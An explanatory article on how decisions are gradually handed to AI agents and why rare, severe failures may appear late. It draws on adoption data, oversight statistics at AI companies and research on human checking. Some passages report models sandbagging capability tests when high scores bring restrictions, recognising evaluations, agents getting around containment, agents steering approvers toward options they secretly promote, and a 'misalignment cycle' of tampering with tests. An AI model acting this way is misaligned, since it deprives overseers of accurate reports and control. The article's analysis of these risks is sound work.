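# Gradual delegation of decisions to AI agents and tail risks that appear late

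## What it means to delegate decisions to AI, and how a risk can appear late

In gradual delegation, people and organisations let AI systems make decisions that a person used to make, usually in small steps that each look sensible. For example, a company lets software draft its purchase orders, later lets it send them, and later still lets it pick the suppliers. The safety concern is that a rare and severe failure may not occur during the early steps, and may appear only once the software makes a great many decisions, or very important ones.

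In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace the fear of losing control over machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. They distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people lose control because they rely on AI for too many decisions. Gradual delegation leads mostly towards the passive form. Paul Christiano, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues have described how many small handovers might lead to it.

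An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, to pursue a goal someone gave it. Researchers differ on which systems count as agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and find that all of them include autonomy, which they define as the capacity to act without outside direction or control. They rate degrees of autonomy on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, are willing to call even a robot vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as one keeps its limits in mind. The agents that matter for delegation are much more autonomous, and most of them have a language model at their core.

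Delegation means letting an agent make a decision that a person would otherwise have made, which is more than giving it work to do. When a spreadsheet adds up a bill, a person still decides whether to pay it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, similarly distinguish delegation from splitting a job into tasks, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility for the result. People delegate because they cannot spell everything out beforehand. As Chai and Railton observe, a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. Leaving those actions to the taxi makes it convenient, but also means the passenger gives up control over them.

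### A purchasing agent in four stages

A manufacturer might bring an AI agent into its purchasing department. At first, the agent only suggests orders, and an employee decides which ones to place. Then the agent fills in the orders itself and she confirms each one, which researchers call having a human in the loop. After some good months, the company switches on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking a person to confirm each step. Finally, the agent chooses the suppliers and sets the budgets. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

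| Stage | Orders a week | Largest order | Time between human checks | What the agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests orders | 50 | $2,000 | Minutes | Which orders to put forward |
| Places orders a person confirms | 200 | $2,000 | An hour | The details of each order |
| Orders alone | 2,000 | $2,000 | A week | What to buy, and when |
| Chooses suppliers and sets budgets | 2,000 | $500,000 | Three months | Whom to buy from, and how much to spend |

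Delegation grows here along four dimensions: the number of decisions, the stakes of each, the length of unsupervised work, and the kind of decision. These can grow separately. When the company switches on auto-approve, the number of orders rises tenfold and the agent works alone for a week at a time, but no single order gets bigger. At the last stage, the largest order grows 250-fold while the weekly number of orders stays the same, so someone who tracked only the number of orders would miss the change.

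The length of a task adds its own risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, says in *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that agents can work on a problem for "hours, days". Small error rates compound over that time, as Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI pointed out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). An agent that gets 99% of steps right, with independent errors, finishes a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The user also finds out about mistakes afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

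The kind of decision is the hardest dimension to quantify, and it may be the most important, because some decisions govern others. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action. Someone may have permission to propose, execute, approve or stop, and changing an authorisation rule also requires authority. An agent that sets budgets is making this last kind of decision, because it determines how large its own later orders can be.

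Companies have already handed some decisions to AI agents. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, describes a gradual transfer of decision authority from people to agents. It distinguishes authority (what an agent may decide) from autonomy (how independently it decides in practice). The last column of the table covers authority, and the column before it covers autonomy. The AI company Anthropic has also let a model run a small shop for a month. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model made up an interaction and then produced related fabrications. People corrected it, and it eventually recovered. Nobody explained what started or ended the episode.

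### Formal and effective authority

In the first two rows of the table, an employee formally makes every purchase. Economists have long known that the person who formally makes a decision may not be the one who determines it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from effective authority (they call it "real authority"), which is actual influence over what is decided.

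Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose a project. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability p, and learning costs her more effort the higher p is. The subordinate learns it with probability q. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If she does not know and the subordinate does, she approves whatever he recommends. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his interests agree with hers. Her expected payoff is therefore

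pB + (1 − p)qαB − the cost of learning,

and the subordinate has effective authority in a share (1 − p)q of all cases. Suppose the employee who confirms orders looks properly into one in ten, and the agent has a well-founded recommendation nine times in ten. Then the agent settles 81% of the decisions and she settles 10%. In the remaining 9% neither knows enough, and the company buys nothing. She has kept the formal right to decide all of them.

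Approving is the best choice for an uninformed boss in this model, not a sign of laziness, because the subordinate's favourite option is good for her on average. The model is about human employees, who have their own interests, but α can also describe software. It measures how well the agent's choices serve the company, and it falls with misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. However, a policy of approving everything can be good on average and still let through an order that ruins the firm.

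An agent's effective authority can also grow without any approvals. If the agent shows the employee three suppliers out of forty, it has done most of the choosing before she sees the screen. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* makes this point about whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker. A system's technical access may also exceed its authorisation, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes. An agent with the login for the company account can spend more than its written limit unless the bank or the software stops it. A company therefore can't tell how much it has delegated from its written rules alone.

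### Exposure, severity and tail risk

An incident is an event in which an agent's action or error causes harm or breaches its instructions. Exposure is the number of decisions or actions in which a failure could occur, and severity is the size of the loss from one incident. For any one type of failure,

expected loss = exposure × chance of failure per decision × average severity.

At 2,000 orders a week, the purchasing agent places about 100,000 orders a year. Suppose it gets the quantity wrong once in 1,000 orders, at a cost of $200 each time. These errors happen about a hundred times a year and cost $20,000 in total, and everyone in the department knows about them. Suppose also that once in a million orders it does something that shuts the factory, at a cost of $5 million. On average this second failure costs $500,000 a year, twenty-five times as much as the first, but in about nine years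 out of ten it doesn't happen at all.

The second failure is a tail risk, which is the risk of an outcome that is very unlikely on any one occasion but very harmful. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when a few large events can dominate the total. The loss in a typical year is then a poor estimate of the average yearly loss.

Severity depends a good deal on reversibility, the ability to undo an action. The company can send back a pallet of paper but can't easily get out of a signed three-year contract. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on authority for tasks whose effects nobody can undo. Reversibility can also mean the ability to return a kind of decision to people after an agent has taken it over. A company can lose that ability even while every individual order remains refundable.

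### Four reasons why a severe harm may come late

A risk appears "late" if it appears after many decisions have been delegated, which may take only months. A company whose agent handles 50 orders a week would wait an average of 385 years for a failure that occurs once in a million orders. At 2,000 orders a week, the average wait is about ten years. If a hundred companies each use the same agent at that rate, one of them will experience the failure every five weeks on average.

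People who expect severe harms to come late may be making any of four claims. Each can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A risk can appear late because agents have made too few decisions for it to show up sooner. An agent may have had the same small chance of causing a disaster since its first day, without any change in the agent or its job. A short clean record is likely whether or not that risk exists. The relevant evidence is how many decisions agents have made, across how many users, and how many incidents there have been. More experience helps in this case, provided that it involves the same kind of decision and that companies share what they find.

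An agent may keep making mistakes at the same rate while each mistake does more damage, for example because people have moved it from buying stationery to buying steel. Counting incidents will not reveal this change. The model used by Yan and colleagues would also miss it, because it lets past incidents raise the rate of later ones but holds the distribution of incident sizes fixed, which is reasonable for their question. Tracking the change requires a record of what agents are entrusted with. Bengio and colleagues offer a usable list in their discussion of where people deploy AI systems: how critical the systems the agent touches are, what access it has to the outside world, and what permissions it has to do things such as move money.

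**Different behaviour in new conditions or with more authority.** Here the chance of failure itself changes, so the agent's past record is no longer a reliable guide to it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. The agent looked competent throughout training, but when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. A purchasing agent could go wrong the same way if it always takes the lowest price. That rule works well while the company has vetted every supplier on its list, but becomes a bad one once the agent starts finding suppliers itself.

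A more troubling case is an agent whose behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. These are laboratory results, and the coin is a toy case, so they show that such changes can happen but give little evidence of how often they will. To learn more, researchers have to deliberately vary the conditions and the agent's authority, because another million orders from the approved list would not settle the question.

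**People can slowly lose the ability to notice and recover from an agent's mistakes.** Even if the agent performs as well as ever, the employees who could have caught its mistakes may get out of practice or leave. An error they would once have fixed in an afternoon may then continue for three months. Yan and colleagues note that slow detection lets incidents accumulate before anyone steps in, although their model assumes that people notice in time. The most direct measurement comes from a medical study, which found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support was about 6% lower three months after they began working with it. A survey of 666 people, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on critical thinking, but the participants rated themselves, and people who think less critically may just use the tools more.

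One clinical study is weak evidence for a claim about whole organisations, and spotting tumours is very different from reading supplier contracts. But the study's design is right, because it tested what people could do with the AI taken away. A company would have to test its own buyers the same way, before it needed them, to find out whether it could still take purchasing back from the AI.

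## How much decision-making has been handed to AI agents so far

Most of what researchers know about delegation to agents comes from software development, because programmers started using agents at scale before other professions did. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, which reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of how people use Claude Code and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Customers' own agents made these calls through Anthropic's API, which lets other software use its models.

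The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, but only for one product. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link their requests into sessions, so the sample shows single actions and not the longer jobs they belong to. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, and a Claude model did most of the classifying.

### Longer unsupervised work and more interruptions

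The researchers estimated how long the agent works alone by timing each turn, from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. They also compared new users with experienced ones.

| Measure | Comparison | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median turn | Autumn 2025 to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Turn length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
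| Sessions on full auto-approve | Users with under 50 sessions, and with 750 | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Users with about 10 sessions, and experienced users | 5% | About 9% |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff only | August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

The growth came from a small number of very long turns, while nearly every percentile of turn length below the 99th stayed about the same. The growth was smooth, with no jump at each new model release, which suggests to Anthropic that users were building trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the newcomers lowered the figure. Still, a rise of about three months followed by a dip is weak evidence of a trend.

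Time is also an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that splits its work among several helpers does the same amount in less time. Harder tasks take longer. More importantly for delegation, the length of a turn is a poor measure of what the agent decided during it, since an agent can spend forty minutes running harmless tests or delete a customer database in two seconds.

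Claude Code asks for permission at each step unless the user changes the setting, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people setting up the product the way they always wanted it. New and experienced users also aren't necessarily the same kind of people. The comparisons by experience cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone in that group who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged at least about five a day. Such keen users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

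Interruptions rise from 5% to 9% as users gain experience, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still actively monitoring the agent. Someone who confirms every action has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who has switched on auto-approve has to step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show whether users interrupted the turns that most needed it. More experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

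Claude Code also hands some decisions back to the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of cases, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches. The user then has the formal authority to choose, but the agent has drawn up the options.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Part of its evidence is that success rates on the hardest tasks doubled among its own staff while their interventions fell. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the longest turns in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. If Anthropic is right, delegation could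 grow quickly without any new model, because people would only have to change how they use existing ones.

As Anthropic points out, these two numbers aren't directly comparable. Five hours is how long a person would need, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, and METR's tests involve no interruptions or real consequences. The five-hour figure is also for tasks the agent completes only half the time, and few companies would give their purchasing to an agent that fails that often. The size of the overhang depends on how reliable an agent has to be, and for decisions that could ruin a firm there may be no overhang.

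### What the agents do outside software

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The first two figures are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, those of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes classified a call as having human involvement when it had none. However, a customer may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

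People were also less involved in harder work. They appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. This is partly because people don't want to approve several hundred steps one at a time.

The 0.8% is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Some were probably trivial, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Irreversibility is only one part of severity, and the study doesn't measure how much harm these actions could do. The sample also counts actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits a file a hundred times has a hundred times the weight of an agent that makes one large payment. The share of *agents* that can do something irreversible could therefore be much larger than 0.8%.

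Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. The rest included many tasks people might want a personal agent to do, such as making restaurant reservations, watching email inboxes for urgent messages, sending meeting reminders and trading cryptocurrency. The researchers had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and few groups scored high on both. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

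The researchers couldn't confirm that the trades were real, and they believe many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. These examples show that people try such uses, but not how many people let an agent spend their money or how much it may spend before it has to ask. It is also unclear whether other fields will follow software. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal opinion takes nearly as much expertise as writing one, so trust in agents may grow more slowly there.

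### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Four months later, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked directly at the decisions made in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), then credited each one to the user or to Claude.

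On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These figures are the closest yet to a direct measurement of delegation. In the purchasing example, the employee still mostly decides what the company needs, and the agent works out how to get it.

People who hand over more decisions to an AI agent tend to hand over more actions too. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It also took twelve actions per prompt for experts in the subject, compared with five for novices. So at least in software, the people who delegate most per instruction are often those best able to judge the result.

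Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software (including deploying it and running live systems) rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and by that rough measure the average task's value rose by 27%. This suggests that the stakes are growing along with the volume, although a more expensive task isn't always more dangerous.

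Two features of the method probably make people's role look larger or more important than it is. The study left out non-interactive use, in which nobody sits at the keyboard giving instructions. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions there. The method also counts decisions without weighing them by their consequences, so the 70% of planning decisions that people make may not be the most important ones. The figure is an average for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether people's share is shrinking.

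Delegation isn't rising everywhere. In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic found that collaborative use, where a person works back and forth with the model, had grown to just over half of conversations on its consumer site, Claude.ai. Automated use dominated on the API, which companies use to build their own products.

### Adoption by firms

The representative figures for firms cover AI in general, not agents specifically. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey from late April 2026 in which 19.8% of businesses had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, and 23.0% expected to do so within six months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 35.3% were using it in late March. The survey's overall figure was 10% in October 2025, but the Bureau then changed the question from AI use in "the production of goods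 and services" to use in any business function. Much of the apparent doubling may come from the new wording. Under the old wording, use had grown by 4 percentage points in a year.

To separate serious use from hype, Yu and colleagues examined the annual reports that large American companies file with the securities regulator, in which false statements are illegal. They extracted the paragraphs about AI and had a language model score each firm from 1 (no sign that it uses AI) to 5 (AI is a core part of its strategy and finances). In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances. The two groups totaled 5% in 2022. Technology companies accounted for about two-thirds of the deep adopters.

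These numbers set an upper bound on how far AI had spread through large companies, but they are a poor guide to how many decisions it makes. A firm could score 5 because a recommendation system runs its main product, even if it uses no agents internally. Another could let an agent pay invoices and never mention it to investors.

Surveys that do ask about agents tend to have less representative samples. Anthropic, which sells agents, and a research partner surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, and 57% of the organisations surveyed used agents for multi-step work. That is nearly three times the Census Bureau's figure for AI of any kind, but technical leaders are more likely to use agents than the average business owner.

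### How far AI companies have delegated their own research

The companies that build AI are also among its heaviest users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. This case is especially interesting because the agents may affect how their successors behave.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this process "handoff". The paper is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing the work and making two kinds of decision. *Direction-setting* means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. *Authorisation* means approving steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or relaxing the oversight of agents.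 A company can hand over any of these while keeping the others. The paper defines handoff as complete only when agents have both the ability and the authority to do all of them without people.

Handoff to AI agents has gone furthest in doing the work itself. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. At OpenAI, agents' total working time overtook that of human researchers only around June 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 for November. These ratios measure effort, and OpenAI warns that their relationship to research progress is uncertain. Agents may spend much of their time on tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

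A better-known number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the company will publish such measures regularly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026 and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

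"AI leads", the second-highest level, means the agent does most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. At the level below, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of work under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached at least "AI collaborates", and none had reached full autonomy.

Some of the jump from under 1% to 26% may be a threshold effect. If many tasks were already near the top of "AI collaborates", a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them into "leads" within a few months. A Claude model also did the rating, and outsiders haven't reproduced the result. The increase shows a rapid change in who does the work, but it doesn't mean that agents approve a quarter of Anthropic's decisions, since the definition of "leads" leaves approval with people.

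Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those flagged. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and that people review at most 0.0001% of them. A different system checks actions before they happen. According to IT之家, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026.

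The tiny share that people review is an underestimate because it counts only dedicated safety review. It leaves out engineers reading the code that agents write for them. Safety reviewers also look at the cases that monitors rank as most serious, which is more sensible than picking 50 at random. Whether 50 is enough depends on how many serious problems the monitors miss and how many the reviewers then miss. Apollo Research has tested some companies' monitors by planting failures for them to find, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

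Oversight needs to be fast as well as accurate. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a large incident would make such delays far worse. If it produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take about two years. A company would presumably assign more reviewers, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

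Public evidence is mixed on how much agents set the direction of research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that very little of it was high-level planning. However, output is a bad measure of planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while carrying out the next one takes thousands of lines. A more informative finding is that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In one Anthropic project, by contrast, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the overall direction.

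METR spent August to October 2026 examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Globaia reports in a summary of the findings that models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the findings very well.

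The handoff paper is inconsistent about whether companies are letting AI agents authorise decisions. Its summary concludes from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but its detailed section says that people still control consequential go/no-go decisions. The detailed section is better supported, because the 26% covers work that people still approve. OpenAI likewise says that people set its priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

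Still, these are companies' descriptions of who has formal authority. If an agent writes the safety assessment, summarises the test results and recommends release, the executive who signs may contribute little to the decision. Pistillo and colleagues make this point, and mention a trial in which people mostly chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. Nobody has published evidence on how often this happens when a company decides whether to release a model.

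The paper predicts that the handoff of decisions to AI will be complete soon, and says that AI companies themselves foresee this between 2027 and 2028. This seems to confuse what AI will be able to do with what it will be allowed to decide. OpenAI does aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but describes it as working under human supervision, and says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI. A company could reach that goal and still require people to approve important decisions. It could also drop that requirement before reaching the goal, if waiting for people became too expensive.

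The paper's main concern is a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with the wrong aims helps to train its successor and passes those aims on, or interferes with the tests that would have revealed them, and each generation is more capable than the last. The paper presents this as a possibility and gives evidence relevant to parts of it. Standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, and agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. It is much harder to establish whether an agent could shape its successor's aims without anyone noticing, and the figures on handoff don't measure that, although they do show that agents are getting more opportunities to try.

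### The share of important decisions that nobody has counted

None of these studies measures what share of consequential decisions AI agents make. Measuring this would require a list of consequential decisions, a way to weight them by their stakes, and a way to tell who determined each outcome. Anthropic's study of coding sessions comes closest because it lists decisions and attributes them to someone. But it takes them from conversation transcripts, which don't show whether a person who said yes had thought about the decision.

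Pistillo and colleagues propose ways to measure how much companies delegate to AI agents. A company could publish the list of decisions it reserves for people and report each time an agent made one of them. It could report automation levels separately for each line of research, because an average across them can hide one where agents already lead every task. It could also disclose how much computing power agents may use for experiments without asking permission.

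Their most useful suggestion is to slip deliberately flawed proposals in among real ones and count how many the human approvers reject. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. The test measures effective authority directly. If the employee in the purchasing department approves nineteen out of twenty absurd orders, the agent is deciding what the company buys, even though she still clicks "confirm". People who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally check proposals.

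Even a good score would cover only one company at one moment. Estimating the risk of a rare disaster also requires knowing how many organisations have given the same model the same kind of authority, and how large a loss it could cause in each.

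## Why delegation tends to grow: experience, cost and competition

Checking an agent's work takes time, and it looks less worthwhile each time the work turns out to be fine. A sensible person will therefore check a lot at first and less later. This is often the right decision, but it can leave the person exposed to a disaster with no warning signs in the agent's record.

### When checking stops paying

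Suppose the employee in the purchasing department can check an order for $1, and that a check always catches an ordinary mistake. She should keep checking as long as

estimated chance of failure × loss from a failure > cost of a check.

She doesn't know the chance of failure, so she has to estimate it from the orders so far. If she starts by assuming that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior), her estimate after n successes and no failures should be 1/(n + 2). That is 1 in 2 before the first order, 1 in 12 after ten successes and 1 in 102 after a hundred.

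If an ordinary failure costs $500 and a check costs $1, checking costs more than it is expected to save once 500/(n + 2) falls below 1, which happens after n = 499 successes. If a check cost $5, she would stop after 99.

For ordinary mistakes, this rule works well and corrects itself. If the 500th order goes wrong and she hears about it, her estimate rises to 2/502. A check is then worth about $2 again, and she needs another 499 orders without a mistake before she stops checking.

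If there is also a failure that happens once in a million orders and costs $10 million, it adds an average loss of $10 per order. A $1 check would then still pay for itself if it prevented more than a tenth of these failures. But there is a 99.95% chance that the failure did not occur in the first 499 orders. Nearly everyone in her position would therefore see the same clean record and stop checking at the same point, whether or not the failure was possible.

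Her mistake is the size of the loss she put into the formula. She used $500 because the failures she knows about cost that much. If she used $10 million instead, she would have to check about ten million orders, which no company would pay for. The rule's reliability depends on how well she understands what can go wrong, and experience with small mistakes does little to improve that understanding.

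*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off more fully for tasks with many steps. An early mistake can spoil every later step, so someone who checks only at the end may have to start again. The model places checks where they minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. In a test with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it.

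People don't always want less checking, at least when agents fail often. The paper cites accuracy of only about 30% on multi-step tests, and its calculation of how often to check leads to fewer checks as agents improve. The calculation counts only time, so a failure that costs $10 million affects the schedule of checks no more than one that wastes twenty minutes.

It is less clear how often people check AI output in practice. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check it, for example against other online sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites surveys that suggest less checking. In one, fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and in another, 66% of employees trusted it without checking. Someone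 who checks medical advice but not a draft email could truthfully report either checking or not checking. Usage records are better evidence, and in Claude Code, full auto-approve is more common among experienced users.

### Learning about rare losses from experience

Few people calculate 1/(n + 2), and psychologists have studied how people choose when they learn about a risk by trying it out. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one possible outcome. They could press as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money, and they typically stopped after about 15 presses.

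| Option with the higher average payoff | Alternative | Chose it when told the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The middle row resembles the decision about whether to check, because it sets a small certain loss against a rare large one. Most students who knew the odds accepted the certain loss, while most who had sampled took the gamble. Among the samplers, all 12 who had seen the large loss less often than its true odds implied gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13. The stakes were only two cents a point, and a 10% risk is much larger than the tail risks that matter for agents.

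Researchers disagree about why this happens. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the students had judged what they saw accurately but had seen too few outcomes. In a small sample, most people see a rare event less often than its true odds, and many never see it. When Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students, the students' estimates of the odds closely matched the frequencies they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error isn't the whole explanation.

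The largest body of evidence partly supports both sides. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained even when sampling error was almost eliminated.

Fox and Hadar's explanation is the more worrying one for delegation. Training might help people who misjudge their experience, but it can't help an employee who has seen 499 clean orders and never the event, even if her judgement is perfect.

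Telling people about the risk can help. In Vicente and Matute's medical experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants adopted less of an AI system's bias when the researchers stressed its risk of error. But experience can weaken the effect of a warning. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. A company also can't tell people the odds of a failure that nobody has thought of.

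Having a language model decide when to check would not necessarily help either. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that language models also give rare events too little weight when they learn from feedback, although they learn differently from people.

### Normalisation of deviance

So far, the employee has seen no warning, but organisations can also see warnings and get used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of its boosters.

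Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the shuttle's O-rings, and they had tried to fix the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to make a large change. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

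Vaughan, who doesn't portray the engineers as reckless, explains in her chapter *System Effects* that the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so neither the O-ring erosion nor the falling foam that later destroyed the shuttle Columbia stood out as a sign of danger at the time.

The same thing could happen with a purchasing agent. Suppose it places an order for $2,060 when its limit is $2,000. The part was needed and the price was fair, so the company allows a 5% margin. A few months later the agent spends $2,200, again with good reason, and the company widens the margin. After two years it routinely places $3,000 orders, although nobody would have approved that increase all at once. The company took each overrun as evidence that the limit was too strict, when it should have been a warning that the limit didn't hold.

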